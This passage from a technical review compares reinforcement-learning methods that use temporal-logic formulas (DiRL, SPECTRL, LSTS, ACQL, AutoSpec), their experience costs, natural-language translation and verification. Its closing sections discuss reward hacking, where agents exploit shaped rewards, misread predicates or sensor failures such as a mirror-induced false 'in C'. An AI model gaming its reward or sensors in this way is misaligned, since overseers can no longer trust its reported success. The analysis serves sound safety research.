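where J_k is the satisfaction probability of the policy used in episode k. Their regret grows in proportion to √K, so the average shortfall per episode tends to 0. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 100 times as many episodes. The algorithm keeps a range of plausible values for each transition probability and follows the policy that would be best if the true values were as favourable as possible. It also gives each episode a deadline, so that a run that gets stuck doesn't continue forever. In a grid-world test, it converged in fewer episodes than a PAC algorithm by Perez and colleagues.

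This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because Majumdar and colleagues assume a known minimum transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues also object that a regret bound allows infinitely many bad policies. For example, an algorithm that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on will fail infinitely often, but its average regret after 10,000 episodes is only 1%.

Palasamudram and colleagues don't assume a minimum probability. Their algorithm guesses one, and in stage k it sets the guess, the error tolerance and the failure probability all to 1/2ᵏ. If the true minimum is one in a million, the guess is low enough from stage 20 on, and every later stage has a valid PAC guarantee. Once the tolerance is also smaller than the gap between the best memoryless policy and the next best, any policy within the tolerance of optimal is optimal. As in Le and colleagues' method,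 the failure probabilities have a finite sum, so the algorithm almost surely produces only optimal policies from some stage on.

The learner can't determine when this has happened, because it isn't given the minimum probability or the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each. The policies typically reached their final success rate by stage 2. In the benchmark they describe in detail, the algorithm couldn't show that its policy was good until much later, because the upper and lower bounds on the success rate began to converge only around stage 16.

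### What a time limit changes

In practice, most training runs have a fixed length, such as the 40 steps in the SPECTRL experiments. A formula with that deadline is finitary, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. Jothimurugan and colleagues consider such specifications sufficient for many practical tasks.

The deadline removes the difficulty by making rare events unimportant. If the agent in the two-environment example has only 1,000 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy succeeds in just 0.1% of runs. The wrong action is then almost as good as the right one, so the learner doesn't need to tell them apart.

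That is reasonable if the robot really has only 1,000 steps. If it will patrol indefinitely, the guarantee covers the wrong task. A policy with a one in 100,000 chance of a collision at each step avoids collisions in 99% of 1,000-step runs, so it would satisfy a PAC guarantee with a tolerance of 0.01 even if a perfectly safe policy exists. A robot following that policy at ten steps per second would almost certainly collide with something on its first day.

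When a task has a deadline, compilation has a theoretical advantage because the PAC guarantees of existing algorithms apply to the 0-or-1 reward, while DiRL can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. A shaped reward keeps the guarantee only if shaping preserves the ranking of policies. The theorems also assume finitely many states and actions, so they don't cover a neural network that controls a robot with continuous positions and speeds, whichever strategy trained it.

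## Whether using the formula's structure saves experience

For robots with continuous positions and speeds, the evidence on how much experience each strategy needs comes from experiments. A calculation shows why the formula's structure might help. Suppose a task has five stages, and an untrained robot completes each by chance in one attempt out of 10. If the only reward comes at the end, the robot first receives it after about 10⁵ = 100,000 episodes on average. If the robot masters each stage before starting the next, it needs about 10 attempts for its first success at each stage, or 50 in total.

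With 20 steps per stage, those 50 attempts take 1,000 steps if the robot can start each one at the beginning of the stage it is learning, and 3,000 if it has to repeat the earlier stages every time. Restarts help, but almost all of the reduction in steps comes from learning the stages one at a time.

A single reward at the end is a weak baseline, however. A shaped reward is the fair comparison, and it closes part of this gap. SPECTRL's compiler gives partial credit for every stage, so its learner also gets a signal for completing the first stage after about 10 episodes. It usually gets some signal sooner, because the score also depends on the distance to the next region.

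The rest of the gap depends on how the learner uses the reward. A robot that always starts at the beginning can practise stage five only in episodes where it completes the first four. If each of those stages succeeds 90% of the time, it reaches stage five in 66% of episodes. SPECTRL's learning algorithm also changes the networks for all stages at once and compares only total scores, so it can miss an improvement in stage five if stage two got worse in the same trial. Partial credit for an easy first stage can also lead the learner into a dead end.

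### DiRL against shaped rewards and reward machines

Jothimurugan and colleagues compared DiRL with SPECTRL, truncated LTL, QRM, HRM and R-AVI. R-AVI is an earlier hierarchical method by three of the same four researchers and, like DiRL, plans over a graph of subtasks. They ran QRM and HRM both with and without counterfactual experience.

The smallest environment was the nine-room building, where the robot chooses a speed and a direction at each step. Most methods did reasonably well on the two tasks without a sequence, which were to reach either of two rooms and to reach one room without touching an obstacle. The next task was to visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room and then the top-right one, with walls blocking the direct way from the bottom-right. Only DiRL and R-AVI learned it. Only DiRL succeeded when there was also an obstacle on the way to the top-left room, which made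 the better first stop the harder one to reach.

The 16-room building tested longer tasks, which Jothimurugan and colleagues built from segments. In each segment, the robot has to reach the diagonally opposite corner of a rectangle of rooms by passing through at least one of the other two corners. The five formulas ranged from half a segment to four segments. No baseline got beyond the second formula, which had one segment, while DiRL quickly learned good policies for all five, and did so again when some doors were blocked.

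The number of steps DiRL needed for a given success rate grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in its graph. This is partly because DiRL spends the same number of episodes on every edge it trains. But longer tasks also need more reliable subtasks. To succeed 80% of the time, a robot has to complete each subtask 89% of the time if there are two and 97% if there are eight. In the experiments, this didn't raise the training needed per edge by much.

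In the third environment, Fetch, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and move it. The goal position was random in one task and fixed in another. The third task ended in a choice between two sequences of two positions. The baselines were also ineffective in this environment. DiRL learned all three tasks, though it took longer on the third.

### How much restarts explain

DiRL could start training from any state it had already visited. The effect on the 16-room tasks is easy to estimate. Suppose all subtasks are equally long, the robot never fails on the way to one, and DiRL trains every edge. If training one edge from its own starting region costs one unit, the totals are:

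| Formula | Possible routes | Subtasks per route | Cost with restarts | Cost without restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a segment | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| One segment | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Two segments | 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Three segments | 8 | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| Four segments | 16 | 8 | 16 | 72 |

With restarts, the experience needed grows linearly with the number of edges. Without them, it grows roughly with the square of the task's length. The linear growth in the experiments therefore depends on restarts, but even quadratic growth is much slower than the exponential growth in the opening calculation.

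Restarts can't explain the whole result, because R-AVI, which needs to be able to start from any region, had them too. Jothimurugan and colleagues also gave it DiRL's regions and graph, but it still failed on the longer tasks. They attribute this failure to R-AVI training every subtask several times from different starting points, whereas DiRL trains each at most once. Their plots count every R-AVI run that reaches the final region, whether or not it satisfies the formula, so the plotted rate is an upper bound on R-AVI's success rate.

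Other parts of the design are harder to weigh. Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote the reward machines for QRM and HRM by hand, with continuous rewards, so those results depend on how good the encodings were. DiRL returns a policy only when its search ends, so each point on its learning curve comes from a separate run with a different training budget. In the nine rooms, the budgets ranged from 3,000 to 30,000 episodes per edge. A user who doesn't know the right budget may have to train several times, and the curves don't include that extra training. They also seem to leave out the runs that measure each subtask's success rate. Finally, the same team developed SPECTRL, R-AVI and DiRL, so it knew how to run its own baselines properly, but it also chose the tasks.

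*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024), by a separate team, tests DiRL and introduces a similar method, LSTS, that doesn't need restarts. LSTS uses the same kind of graph as DiRL but divides the training time differently. A "teacher" program repeatedly picks a subtask for the agent to practise briefly, favouring those on which the agent earns the most reward. Once the agent has a reliable policy for reaching a region, the teacher drops any unfinished subtasks that lead only to that region. To practise a later subtask, the agent starts at the beginning and uses the policies it has already learned. It gets a reward only for completing the current subtask, not for getting closer.

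In the main test, an agent in a grid had to pick up either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal without touching lava. All methods used PPO, and the results are averages over 10 trials:

| Method | Interactions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.7 million | 96% |
| DiRL with a stopping rule | 4.1 million | 95% |
| DiRL | 5.5 million | 94% |
| QRM | 50 million | 5% |
| Reward based on distance in the automaton | 50 million | 0% |
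| Curriculum without an automaton | 50 million | 0% |
| PPO alone | 50 million | 0% |

About half of LSTS's advantage over DiRL comes from the stopping rule, which ends practice on a subtask once the subtask's policy is reliable and has stopped improving. Shukla and colleagues' table shows LSTS using half as many interactions as DiRL, although their introduction says it reduces interactions by orders of magnitude compared with DiRL and other baselines.

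The gap between the methods that learn subtasks separately and the rest is much larger, and neither restarts nor distance-based shaping can explain LSTS's lead. But two of the baselines may be weak. QRM needs an off-policy algorithm, so a version built on PPO probably lost most of its advantage. The baseline shaped by distance in the automaton does reward progress such as picking up a key, but Shukla and colleagues warn that this kind of shaping often works badly. They didn't test SPECTRL's reward, which also depends on distance in the environment. So their results confirm that learning subtasks separately can save a lot of experience, but don't show that it beats a well-shaped reward.

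LSTS also needed fewer interactions than DiRL with the stopping rule on two simulated robots: about 2 million fewer on a wheeled robot with a camera, and 500,000 fewer on an arm that had to push two objects into place. In a search-and-rescue task with 24 possible routes, LSTS succeeded 87% of the time after 8.6 million interactions. QRM and the other baselines succeeded at most 5% of the time after 50 million, but this test didn't include DiRL.

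### Using the formula only to explore

An algorithm can also use the formula to decide where to explore, without changing the reward or dividing up the task. Kantaros and Wang (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Objectives*, did this with Q-learning on the product MDP. Ordinary Q-learning usually takes the action it currently considers best and occasionally a random one. Their version replaces some of the random actions with guided ones. To choose a guided action, the algorithm

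1. counts how many transitions separate each automaton state from an accepting one, ignoring transitions that are physically impossible
2. finds the places in the environment that would move the automaton one transition closer
3. plans the shortest path to the nearest of these places on a map it builds from experience
4. takes the action most likely to lead to the next cell on that path.

The share of guided actions shrinks to zero during training, so the algorithm still aims for the policy with the highest reward.

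Kantaros and Wang tested this on grids of 10 × 10, 20 × 20 and 50 × 50 cells. The table shows the satisfaction probabilities on the largest grid after equal training time, averaged over starting cells and five runs. The baselines were random exploration and two standard alternatives that use estimated values or visit counts:

| Task | Product states | Guided, weaker bias | Guided, strongest bias | Best baseline |
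|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short visiting task | 17,500 | 58–71% | failed | near 0% |
| Five places to visit | 82,500 | 55–64% | failed | under 5% |
| Endless patrol | 40,000 | 45–51% | poor | under 20% |
| Either of two tasks | 160,000 | 71–78% | 80% | 60% |

The advantage was much smaller on problems with fewer than 10,000 product states, where the baselines typically caught up after a few thousand episodes. Too much guidance could also hurt. Kantaros and Wang suggest that the strongest bias kept the agent close to one promising path, so it never learned what to do elsewhere.

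Every method used the same reward and none used restarts, so differences in reward or restarts can't explain these gains. But the guided agent also had a map, which the baselines lacked. Some of the saving may come from the map, since modelling the environment can also save experience. Hau and Abate, for instance, report that their model-based planner needs less experience than a traditional model-free method. A baseline with the same map but no automaton would show how much the formula contributes.

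The guidance can also be short-sighted. In the warehouse, X and E both move the automaton one transition closer, so the algorithm would guide the robot to whichever is nearer, even if that is E. Kantaros and Wang acknowledge that the shortest path through the automaton may be hard to follow in the environment. The mistake is less serious than in HRM because it affects only exploration, so Q-learning can still find the better route.

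### Turning failures into practice

Access to the automaton doesn't save much experience if the learner still has to wait for a distant reward. The clearest evidence is in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025). Its method, ACQL, trains one policy that receives the automaton's state and the coordinates of the current subgoals. Like the method of Olivieri and colleagues, ACQL relabels failed runs with hindsight experience replay (HER). It rules out dangerous actions using a separate estimate of the worst future safety violation.

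They compared ACQL with CRM plus shaping and with the Logical Options Framework (LOF), which learns one policy per subgoal and plans over them. The agents were a point mass, a quadcopter and a four-legged robot. ACQL and CRM each had 5 million interactions, while LOF had 5 million for each of its policies. Averaged over the three agents, the success rates were:

| Task | ACQL | LOF | CRM with shaping |
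|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94% | 96% | under 1% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 90% | 21% |
| One goal and an obstacle | 93% | 8% | 3% |
| Two goals, obstacle only until the first | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| Endless loop and an obstacle | 74% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods use the automaton, so the differences in their results show that how a method uses it also matters. Without obstacles, LOF's separate policies for the subgoals worked about as well as relabelling. LOF did badly on the obstacle tasks because it relies on penalties to keep the robot safe, and these weren't enough. CRM's reward shaping didn't guide the robot towards a goal.

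Manganaris and colleagues also ran ACQL without HER. Its average success rate on the four tasks other than the loop fell from 91.5% to 12.9%, although the policy still received the automaton's state and the subgoals. HER's relabelling therefore accounts for most of the saving in experience. Proponents of structure can argue that relabelling requires the current goal, which ACQL gets from the formula and a plain reward doesn't reveal. But a designer who compiles the formula could pass the goal's coordinates to a standard algorithm with HER, without planning over the formula or training its subtasks separately.

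### Learning the structure from experience

The November 2026 paper *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* seems to be evidence against the idea that access to the automaton saves experience, because its method works without the automaton and beats two baselines that have it. A predictor network uses the run so far to estimate the chance that the run will satisfy the formula later. The network learns from earlier runs labelled as successes or failures. The policy receives the predictor's internal features instead of an automaton state. The only reward is 1 each time the run newly satisfies the formula, with no shaping.

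In the main comparison, a simulated four-legged robot had to keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, go to a yellow one after any visit to an orange one, and avoid both a red landmark and a second robot. One baseline was CyclER, which gives credit for partial progress through the automaton. The other was LCER, which relabels experience across automaton states much as CRM does. The final average rewards over five training runs were:

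| Method | Final reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-Predictor | 0.091 | 0.003 |
| CyclER | 0.072 | 0.022 |
| LCER | 0.057 | 0.033 |

These final scores don't measure how much experience each method needed. Actor-Predictor was the slowest of the three to converge, which the paper attributes to the missing automaton state and the lack of shaping. This supports giving the learner the automaton to save experience. Gathering the same experience on a physical robot would take about 800 days if each of the 1,000 training rounds used 512 full episodes of 135 seconds.

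Actor-Predictor's higher final score is weak evidence that a learner does better without the automaton. CyclER's results varied so much between runs that its range overlaps with Actor-Predictor's. The training algorithms also differed: Actor-Predictor gives extra weight to the most successful runs, while the baselines use a version of PPO with discounted rewards. On the counting task, where the agent had to do some number of a's and then as many b's, Actor-Predictor reached an average count of 7.4 with this weighting and only 1.0 without it. CyclER, which didn't use the weighting, reached 2.0. To isolate the effect of the automaton, someone would have to train Actor-Predictor's policy with the true automaton state in place of the predicted features.

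The predictor also learns much of the information the automaton would have provided. A linear classifier could recover the correct automaton state from the predictor's internal state more than 99% of the time on the robot tasks and 94% of the time on the counting task. So an agent can build this memory from experience, but it learns more slowly while doing so.

None of this tests the main argument for DiRL, because CyclER and LCER use the automaton for memory, relabelling and partial credit but don't train subtasks separately or plan a route through them. One small experiment came closer by giving the predictor separate outputs for the two halves of a formula, "keep visiting these landmarks in order" and "never touch red". The final reward hardly changed. But the experiment separated a goal from a constraint, while the savings in the opening calculation come from splitting a task into stages.

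### A single distant goal

The opening calculation changes greatly if the task has only one stage and the robot completes it by chance once in 100,000 episodes. DiRL then has no separate stages to learn one after another, so it is equivalent to training on one shaped reward. The nine-room results are consistent with this, since most methods did reasonably well on the tasks without a sequence.

Guided exploration has the same limit. Until the robot has found the goal once, Kantaros and Wang's algorithm can't direct it there, so its guided actions are effectively random. Hindsight relabelling can still help, because it turns every place the robot reaches into a practice goal. But relabelling needs only the goal's coordinates, and the formula's structure adds nothing.

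### An experiment that would separate the causes

DiRL differs from SPECTRL in at least two ways. It learns and plans over separate subtasks, and it can restart in the middle of the task. An experiment that varied these independently, with and without shaping, would have eight versions. The studies above cover only four of them:

| Learner | Always starts at the beginning | Can restart from visited states |
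|---|---|---|
| Whole task, shaped reward | SPECTRL | none |
| Separate subtasks, shaped reward | none | DiRL |
| Whole task, reward only for success | PPO alone | none |
| Separate subtasks, reward only for success | LSTS | none |

The two most useful missing versions are those with a shaped reward. SPECTRL could restart from recorded pairs of an environment state and a monitor state. DiRL could reach each subtask from the beginning, as LSTS does, instead of using restarts. All versions would need the same learning algorithm, the same memory and a separate network for each stage. The comparison would also have to count every step, including those spent reaching a subtask and measuring its success rate.

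The tasks should include a sequence without choices, a choice with a dead end, and a single distant goal. If SPECTRL with restarts matched DiRL, restarts would explain most of the gap. If DiRL without restarts still learned the sequence without choices faster than ordinary SPECTRL, the saving would come from training the subtasks separately. If a gap appeared only on the task with a dead end, planning would be the likely cause. The single goal would be a control, because any advantage there could not come from the formula's structure.

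## What each strategy needs from the formula, and what its errors cost

The comparisons of DiRL with SPECTRL and other methods use formulas that describe the task correctly and predicates that a simulator evaluates exactly. In practice, a user may leave a requirement out of the formula, or the robot's sensors may misread a predicate. Even a correct formula can be too coarse to guide learning.

### A missing requirement

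Suppose people cross the warehouse on a marked walkway W, and the user forgets to forbid the agent from entering it. The trip from X to C succeeds 90% of the time along the walkway and 80% around it. A learner with a faithful compiled reward will use the walkway, and so will DiRL, because both look for the policy most likely to satisfy the formula. DiRL's plan (A, X, C) doesn't show that the route uses the walkway, since it lists only the regions in the formula.

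The specification language can also cause an omission. In SPECTRL, the obstacle constraint stops applying once the robot reaches C, so a robot that then drives into a shelf still counts as having completed its task.

Once somebody notices the omission, it is easy to fix under either strategy. The user adds "Ensuring ¬W" and doesn't have to decide how large a penalty for the walkway should be.

### Misread predicates

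The effect of a sensor error persists in the automaton's state. If the robot's camera wrongly reports "in X" at 1% of steps, the chance of at least one false report in 40 steps is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. After a false report, the automaton marks the first stage as done, and the robot heads for C without having visited X. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) describes the same failure in a mining task, where an agent that mistakes another mineral for gold goes to the depot too early.

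Training can make these errors more frequent, because the agent gets the same reward for a false report as for a true one. Quantitative semantics are especially vulnerable because they score "eventually b" by its best moment, so a single bad distance reading can set the score. This gives the agent an incentive to look for places where the sensor fails.

A planner can make the same mistake. In the earlier example, DiRL measured success rates of 95% for A–E and 5% for E–C, and chose the route through X, which succeeds 81% of the time. Suppose a mirror in E makes the robot report "in C" in 95% of its attempts at E–C. The route through E now appears to succeed at least 90% of the time, so DiRL chooses it, although it works in only about 5% of runs. A 0-or-1 reward based on the same labels would favour the same route. But DiRL's separate success rates could help a person who knows the building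 spot the error, since 95% is suspiciously high for two rooms with no door between them.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) treats this setting as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations instead of the true state. The agent can then keep a probability for each automaton state, much as the machines of Bozkurt and colleagues spread a weight over several states. Suppose the camera reports "in X" in 90% of frames taken in X and 10% of frames taken elsewhere, and the robot starts with a 50% probability of being in X. One report raises that probability to 90%, and a second independent report raises it to 98.8%. A cautious policy would therefore look twice before leaving, although the second look doesn't help if the same misleading sign causes both errors. In the mining task, such a policy might dig in several places before going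 to the depot.

Prob-IRM, a November 2026 method, must learn its reward machine from noisy labels. It uses inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that explain a set of examples, and favours histories whose labels are fairly certain. According to *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, it performs about as well as baselines with hand-written machines and better than methods that use a recurrent network to remember the past.

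### A correct formula that gives too little guidance

Suppose X contains an alcove that the robot can enter but not leave. The formula is still correct, because a robot in the alcove has visited X. As with the trap in the nine-room building, DiRL's A–X policy isn't trained to avoid it. If 40% of arrivals end up in the alcove and the other 60% reach C 90% of the time, X–C succeeds in 54% of attempts.

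A compiled reward for the whole task handles this better in principle, because a run that gets stuck in the alcove scores lower than one that finishes. The reward therefore favors entering X elsewhere, though the learner may still take a long time to discover this.

A formula can also have too few parts. "Eventually C", for example, contains only one subgoal, so DiRL has nothing to plan. A planner depends on the user to choose useful subgoals, while a compiler depends on distances that roughly track progress toward the goal.

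### How AutoSpec refines a formula

Ambadkar and colleagues built AutoSpec for formulas that are correct but coarse. It works with algorithms that train a policy for each edge of a SPECTRL formula's graph, such as DiRL and LSTS. The user sets a target success rate p, and AutoSpec then

1. trains the edge policies and measures how often each one succeeds
2. picks an edge whose policy succeeds less often than p and records runs of that policy
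3. tries four refinement procedures in a fixed order, training a policy for the edge after each one
4. keeps the first refinement that lifts the edge above p, then trains the policies for the new graph.

The four procedures make increasingly large changes to the graph:

- SeqRefine changes the target region and the safe region. It shrinks the target to the convex hull of the points that recorded runs reached, meaning the smallest convex shape that contains them. It also forbids the area where failed runs spent their last few steps before violating the constraint.
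- AddRefine takes the midpoints of successful runs, turns their convex hull into a waypoint, and splits the edge in two.
- PastRefine looks for a flat boundary between the starting states that led to success and those that led to failure. It keeps only the successful side as the start of the edge.
- OrRefine adds a detour through another region that already has an edge to the target.

In the warehouse, PastRefine could cut the alcove out of X, so that DiRL would train A–X to enter the remaining part. OrRefine could get around the missing door between E and C by adding an edge from E to X. A robot that went to E first could then continue to C through X.

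Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined formula also satisfies the original. They check each procedure separately. A run that reaches a smaller region has also reached the larger one containing it, and a run that stays in a smaller safe region has also stayed in the original one. A run through a new waypoint still goes from the original start to the original target under the same constraint. OrRefine requires both halves of the detour to satisfy the failing edge's constraint, so the detour is a valid way to complete that edge.

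Any policy therefore satisfies the original formula at least as often as the refined one. Refinement can't raise the best possible success rate, and it may lower it if a convex hull excludes a useful route. It helps by making a good policy easier to learn. The proof doesn't help with missing requirements, because if the original formula allows the walkway, the refined one may too.

### What AutoSpec gains

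Ambadkar and colleagues first tested each procedure on a building designed to need it, with DiRL as the learner:

| Problem | Procedure | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the goal region is a trap | SeqRefine (target) | 15% | 85% |
| The shortest path uses a dangerous passage | SeqRefine (safe region) | 30% | 75% |
| One subtask is very long | AddRefine | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from some starting points | PastRefine | 40% | 80% |

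In a fifth test, the direct path never succeeded, and OrRefine found another route. AutoSpec also improved DiRL's results on a simulated robot arm with an invisible wall.

The harder test was a building with 100 rooms, where the agent had to reach M1 or M2, then M3, then M4 or M5, then the goal. DiRL almost never succeeded alone but succeeded about 60% of the time with AutoSpec. In five randomly generated buildings, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from about 20% to between 50% and 60%.

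AutoSpec did not help LSTS on the 100-room task. LSTS spread its training over all the edges and never reached M4, M5 or the goal, so AutoSpec had no successful runs to compute a refinement from. AutoSpec can repair a subtask only if the agent sometimes completes it or the graph already contains a detour.

AutoSpec took 390 seconds on average in the random buildings, compared with 240 for DiRL alone, so the comparison somewhat favours AutoSpec. The experiments set p at 99%, but the refinements raised the success rate at the most common bottleneck only from 10–15% to 50–70%. The published algorithm would have rejected those refinements, so the experiments seem to have used a looser rule. No refinement tool can find every useful refinement, because the general problem is undecidable in continuous environments.

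### Asking the user about example runs

A user who can't write a formula may still be able to judge whether a run is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use such judgements to learn formulas in LTL on finite runs. Their learner lists every formula up to a certain size that is consistent with the user's labels so far. It then picks two and looks for a run that they classify differently, which the user labels. Either label eliminates at least one formula. If no such run exists, the two formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops one.

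In one example, a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before making another pickup. At one point the learner's best guess requires a later delivery but allows a second pickup first. The learner shows the user the run "pickup, pickup, deliver", and the user rejects it, which rules out that guess. The learner found the right formula after 16 labels with a hint and 20 without one.

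Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas with a simulated user. When the learner compared all remaining candidates, it identified the formula in every trial. It needed 16.2 labels on average when it could request labels for any sequence of events, and 12.5 when it could request them only for runs possible in a given environment. These figures include the labels for ten initial runs, some of which coincided in the environments. A version that compared only three candidates at a time needed 8.7 labels on average in the environments, but with its default ordering it identified the right formula in only 40 of 80 trials there.

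The user can also give hints, such as "something required is missing". The table shows what happened when the learner used hints about the type of problem:

| Use of the hint | Identified, any sequence | Identified, possible runs only |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Correct hint narrows the search | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
| Wrong hint changes the order of the search | 100 of 100 | 80 of 80 |
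| Wrong hint narrows the search | 74 of 100 | 43 of 80 |

Using a correct hint to narrow the search reduced the number of labels needed by 10% to 16%. That gain is small compared with the risk of a wrong hint, so it seems safer to use hints only to decide which candidates to compare first.

The simulated user never made a mistake, and the learner was given the formula's size to within one symbol. The largest formulas had seven symbols, and allowing candidates of up to nine symbols took over a minute and about 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The learner also can't learn a requirement about the walkway if nobody has supplied a predicate for it.

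A formula learned in one environment may also fail to describe the intended task in another. In a taxi simulator, "reach the destination with the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then reach the destination with them" are equivalent, because the first requires a pickup. The learner may return either formula, but the two might not be equivalent in a different environment. This weakens the argument that a formula carries over more easily than a reward.

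### Translating from natural language

A language model can also translate the user's instructions into a formula. The August 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that over 90% of the LTL formulas that models produce are grammatically valid. Far fewer have the right meaning, and the survey found no study with an error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

For the warehouse, a model might translate "visit X and then C" as Eventually X ∧ Eventually C, which a robot can also satisfy by going to C first. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) describes similar errors, with formulas that look like a standard pattern but mean something else. Long requirements weren't always harder to translate, and all the models handled one with many propositions because its structure matched LTL well.

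Measured translation accuracy depends heavily on the test. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports about 95% for its own method on short formulas in which placeholders such as "prop_1" stand for the predicates. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) also requires systems to match each phrase to a predicate in a specific environment. In its warehouse test, for example, the system has to recognise "glass for alcoholic beverage" as a wine glass. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 1,475 formulas with up to 80 symbols and operators, and counts a translation as correct only if it is logically equivalent to the intended formula.

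| Test | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse sentences with placeholders (English and colleagues) | Small fine-tuned model | 100% |
| Warehouse sentences with real predicates (English and colleagues) | Best combination of components | 46% |
| Varied formulas with placeholders (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 68% |
| The same, other model (Bayat and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
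| Robot navigation with real regions (Bayat and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |

The perfect score comes from a benchmark with only 43 formula templates. The 46% may also be too high, because it matches the share of formulas that correctly classified two sample runs, and a wrong formula can pass that test. In a separate test of matching phrases to predicates, the best model got every phrase right in only 13% of warehouse sentences.

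Bayat and colleagues generated their formulas at random, so their results may make translation look harder than it is for typical robot tasks. They also found that some of their English sentences were faulty, and accuracy rose by about ten points after they rewrote 29% of the paraphrases.

Bayat and colleagues reduce the risk by translating the formula back into English with fixed rules and asking the user to confirm it. The faulty formula above would become "eventually X holds and eventually C holds", and an attentive user might notice that the order is missing. They leave measuring how well this check catches errors to future work.

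### What an overseer can check

Under either strategy, an overseer can test the finished policy against the formula instead of the training reward, for example by running the policy 1,000 times and counting the runs that satisfy the formula. If they all do, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. DiRL also reports a success rate for each subtask, which helps locate a problem.

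This test has the same blind spots as the formula. It counts a trip along the walkway as a success, and it accepts a false "in X" if the labels come from the robot's own sensors. An overseer can avoid the second problem by taking labels from an independent source, such as ceiling cameras. For tasks without a deadline, no finite set of runs can settle whether the policy satisfies the formula.

Formal verification can cover all possible runs, but it needs a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. Most tools overestimate the set of states the robot could be in at each step, and these errors accumulate over a long run. Jothimurugan argues in his thesis that dividing the task into subtasks makes both learning and verification easier.

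Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, tried this on a simulated model of a small racing car. They divided tracks into five kinds of segment, a straight and four turns, and trained a separate neural network for each. Each segment has an entry region and an exit region. They verified that

- from anywhere in the entry region, the car reaches the exit region within a fixed time without touching a wall
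- the exit region of every segment leads into the entry region of any segment that may follow.

Together, these facts guarantee that the car can complete any track made of the five segments, however long. An algorithm finds suitable regions from simulated runs, so nobody has to choose them by hand. The car senses its surroundings only through a laser sensor, and another network predicts which segment it is in. That network can be wrong, for example when a sharp turn still looks like a straight. The proof covers such mistakes because it checks the complete controller, including this network. But the proof applies to the model, and a real car may differ.

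Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, extended the idea to SPECTRL formulas and random movement. For each edge, they train a policy together with a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number. V must be at most 1 in the starting region and at least λ in the unsafe region. Until the robot reaches its target, the expected value of V must fall by a factor γ < 1 at every step. A quantity that falls on average seldom climbs from 1 to λ, and the chance of this is at most 1/λ. Žikelić and colleagues improve the resulting bound to

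Pr[ reach the target safely ] ≥ 1 − γᴺ/λ,

where the robot needs at least N steps to reach the unsafe region. With λ = 10, γ = 0.99 and N = 20, the bound is 91.8% instead of 90%.

Because the certificate holds from every state in the starting region, Žikelić and colleagues can multiply the bounds along a path without knowing where in each region the robot will arrive. DiRL has to measure those arrival points.

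The method was tested in a nine-room building with random disturbances. A single policy trained for the whole trip sometimes hit a wall, and the verifier couldn't give it any guarantee. After the trip was divided into subtasks, the program found a route of three subtasks that it could verify. The guarantees were modest, at 75.1% for one move to a neighbouring room and 71.4% for the next. Together, the two moves guarantee only 54%, slightly less than the 57.7% for a single policy covering both. The method also requires a model of how the robot moves and how the disturbances are distributed, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't.

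Piecewise verification works better on policies with clear boundaries between subtasks. DiRL produces such policies, and a compiler like SPECTRL's could too, because it trains a separate network for each monitor state.

### How far formulas prevent reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without accomplishing the task. Jothimurugan lists it among the problems of hand-written rewards. Ambadkar, in a 2026 summary of his thesis, presents specifications as a principled alternative. Specifications protect against reward hacking to a degree that depends on what the agent exploits.

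A formula helps most when the agent exploits the shaped reward. A robot trained on a distance-based reward might wait against the wall of E because C is close in a straight line. Its reward could be fairly high, but a test against the formula would show that it never reaches C. The compiler doesn't prevent this, so the designer still has to change the distances or the weights and train again. Rewards based on average robustness can also favour a policy that succeeds less often.

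DiRL gives some protection during training because its planner avoids subtasks with low success rates. But if the formula allows no other route, its policy fails too.

Neither strategy protects against an agent that exploits the formula or its predicates. The robot on the walkway and the robot fooled by the mirror both achieve high measured success rates. A stronger learner would probably find such loopholes more often, and choosing the policy with the best test score would favour policies that use them. The experiments on SPECTRL, DiRL and AutoSpec measure success by the formula and the simulator's labels, so they provide no evidence about how often agents exploit these loopholes.
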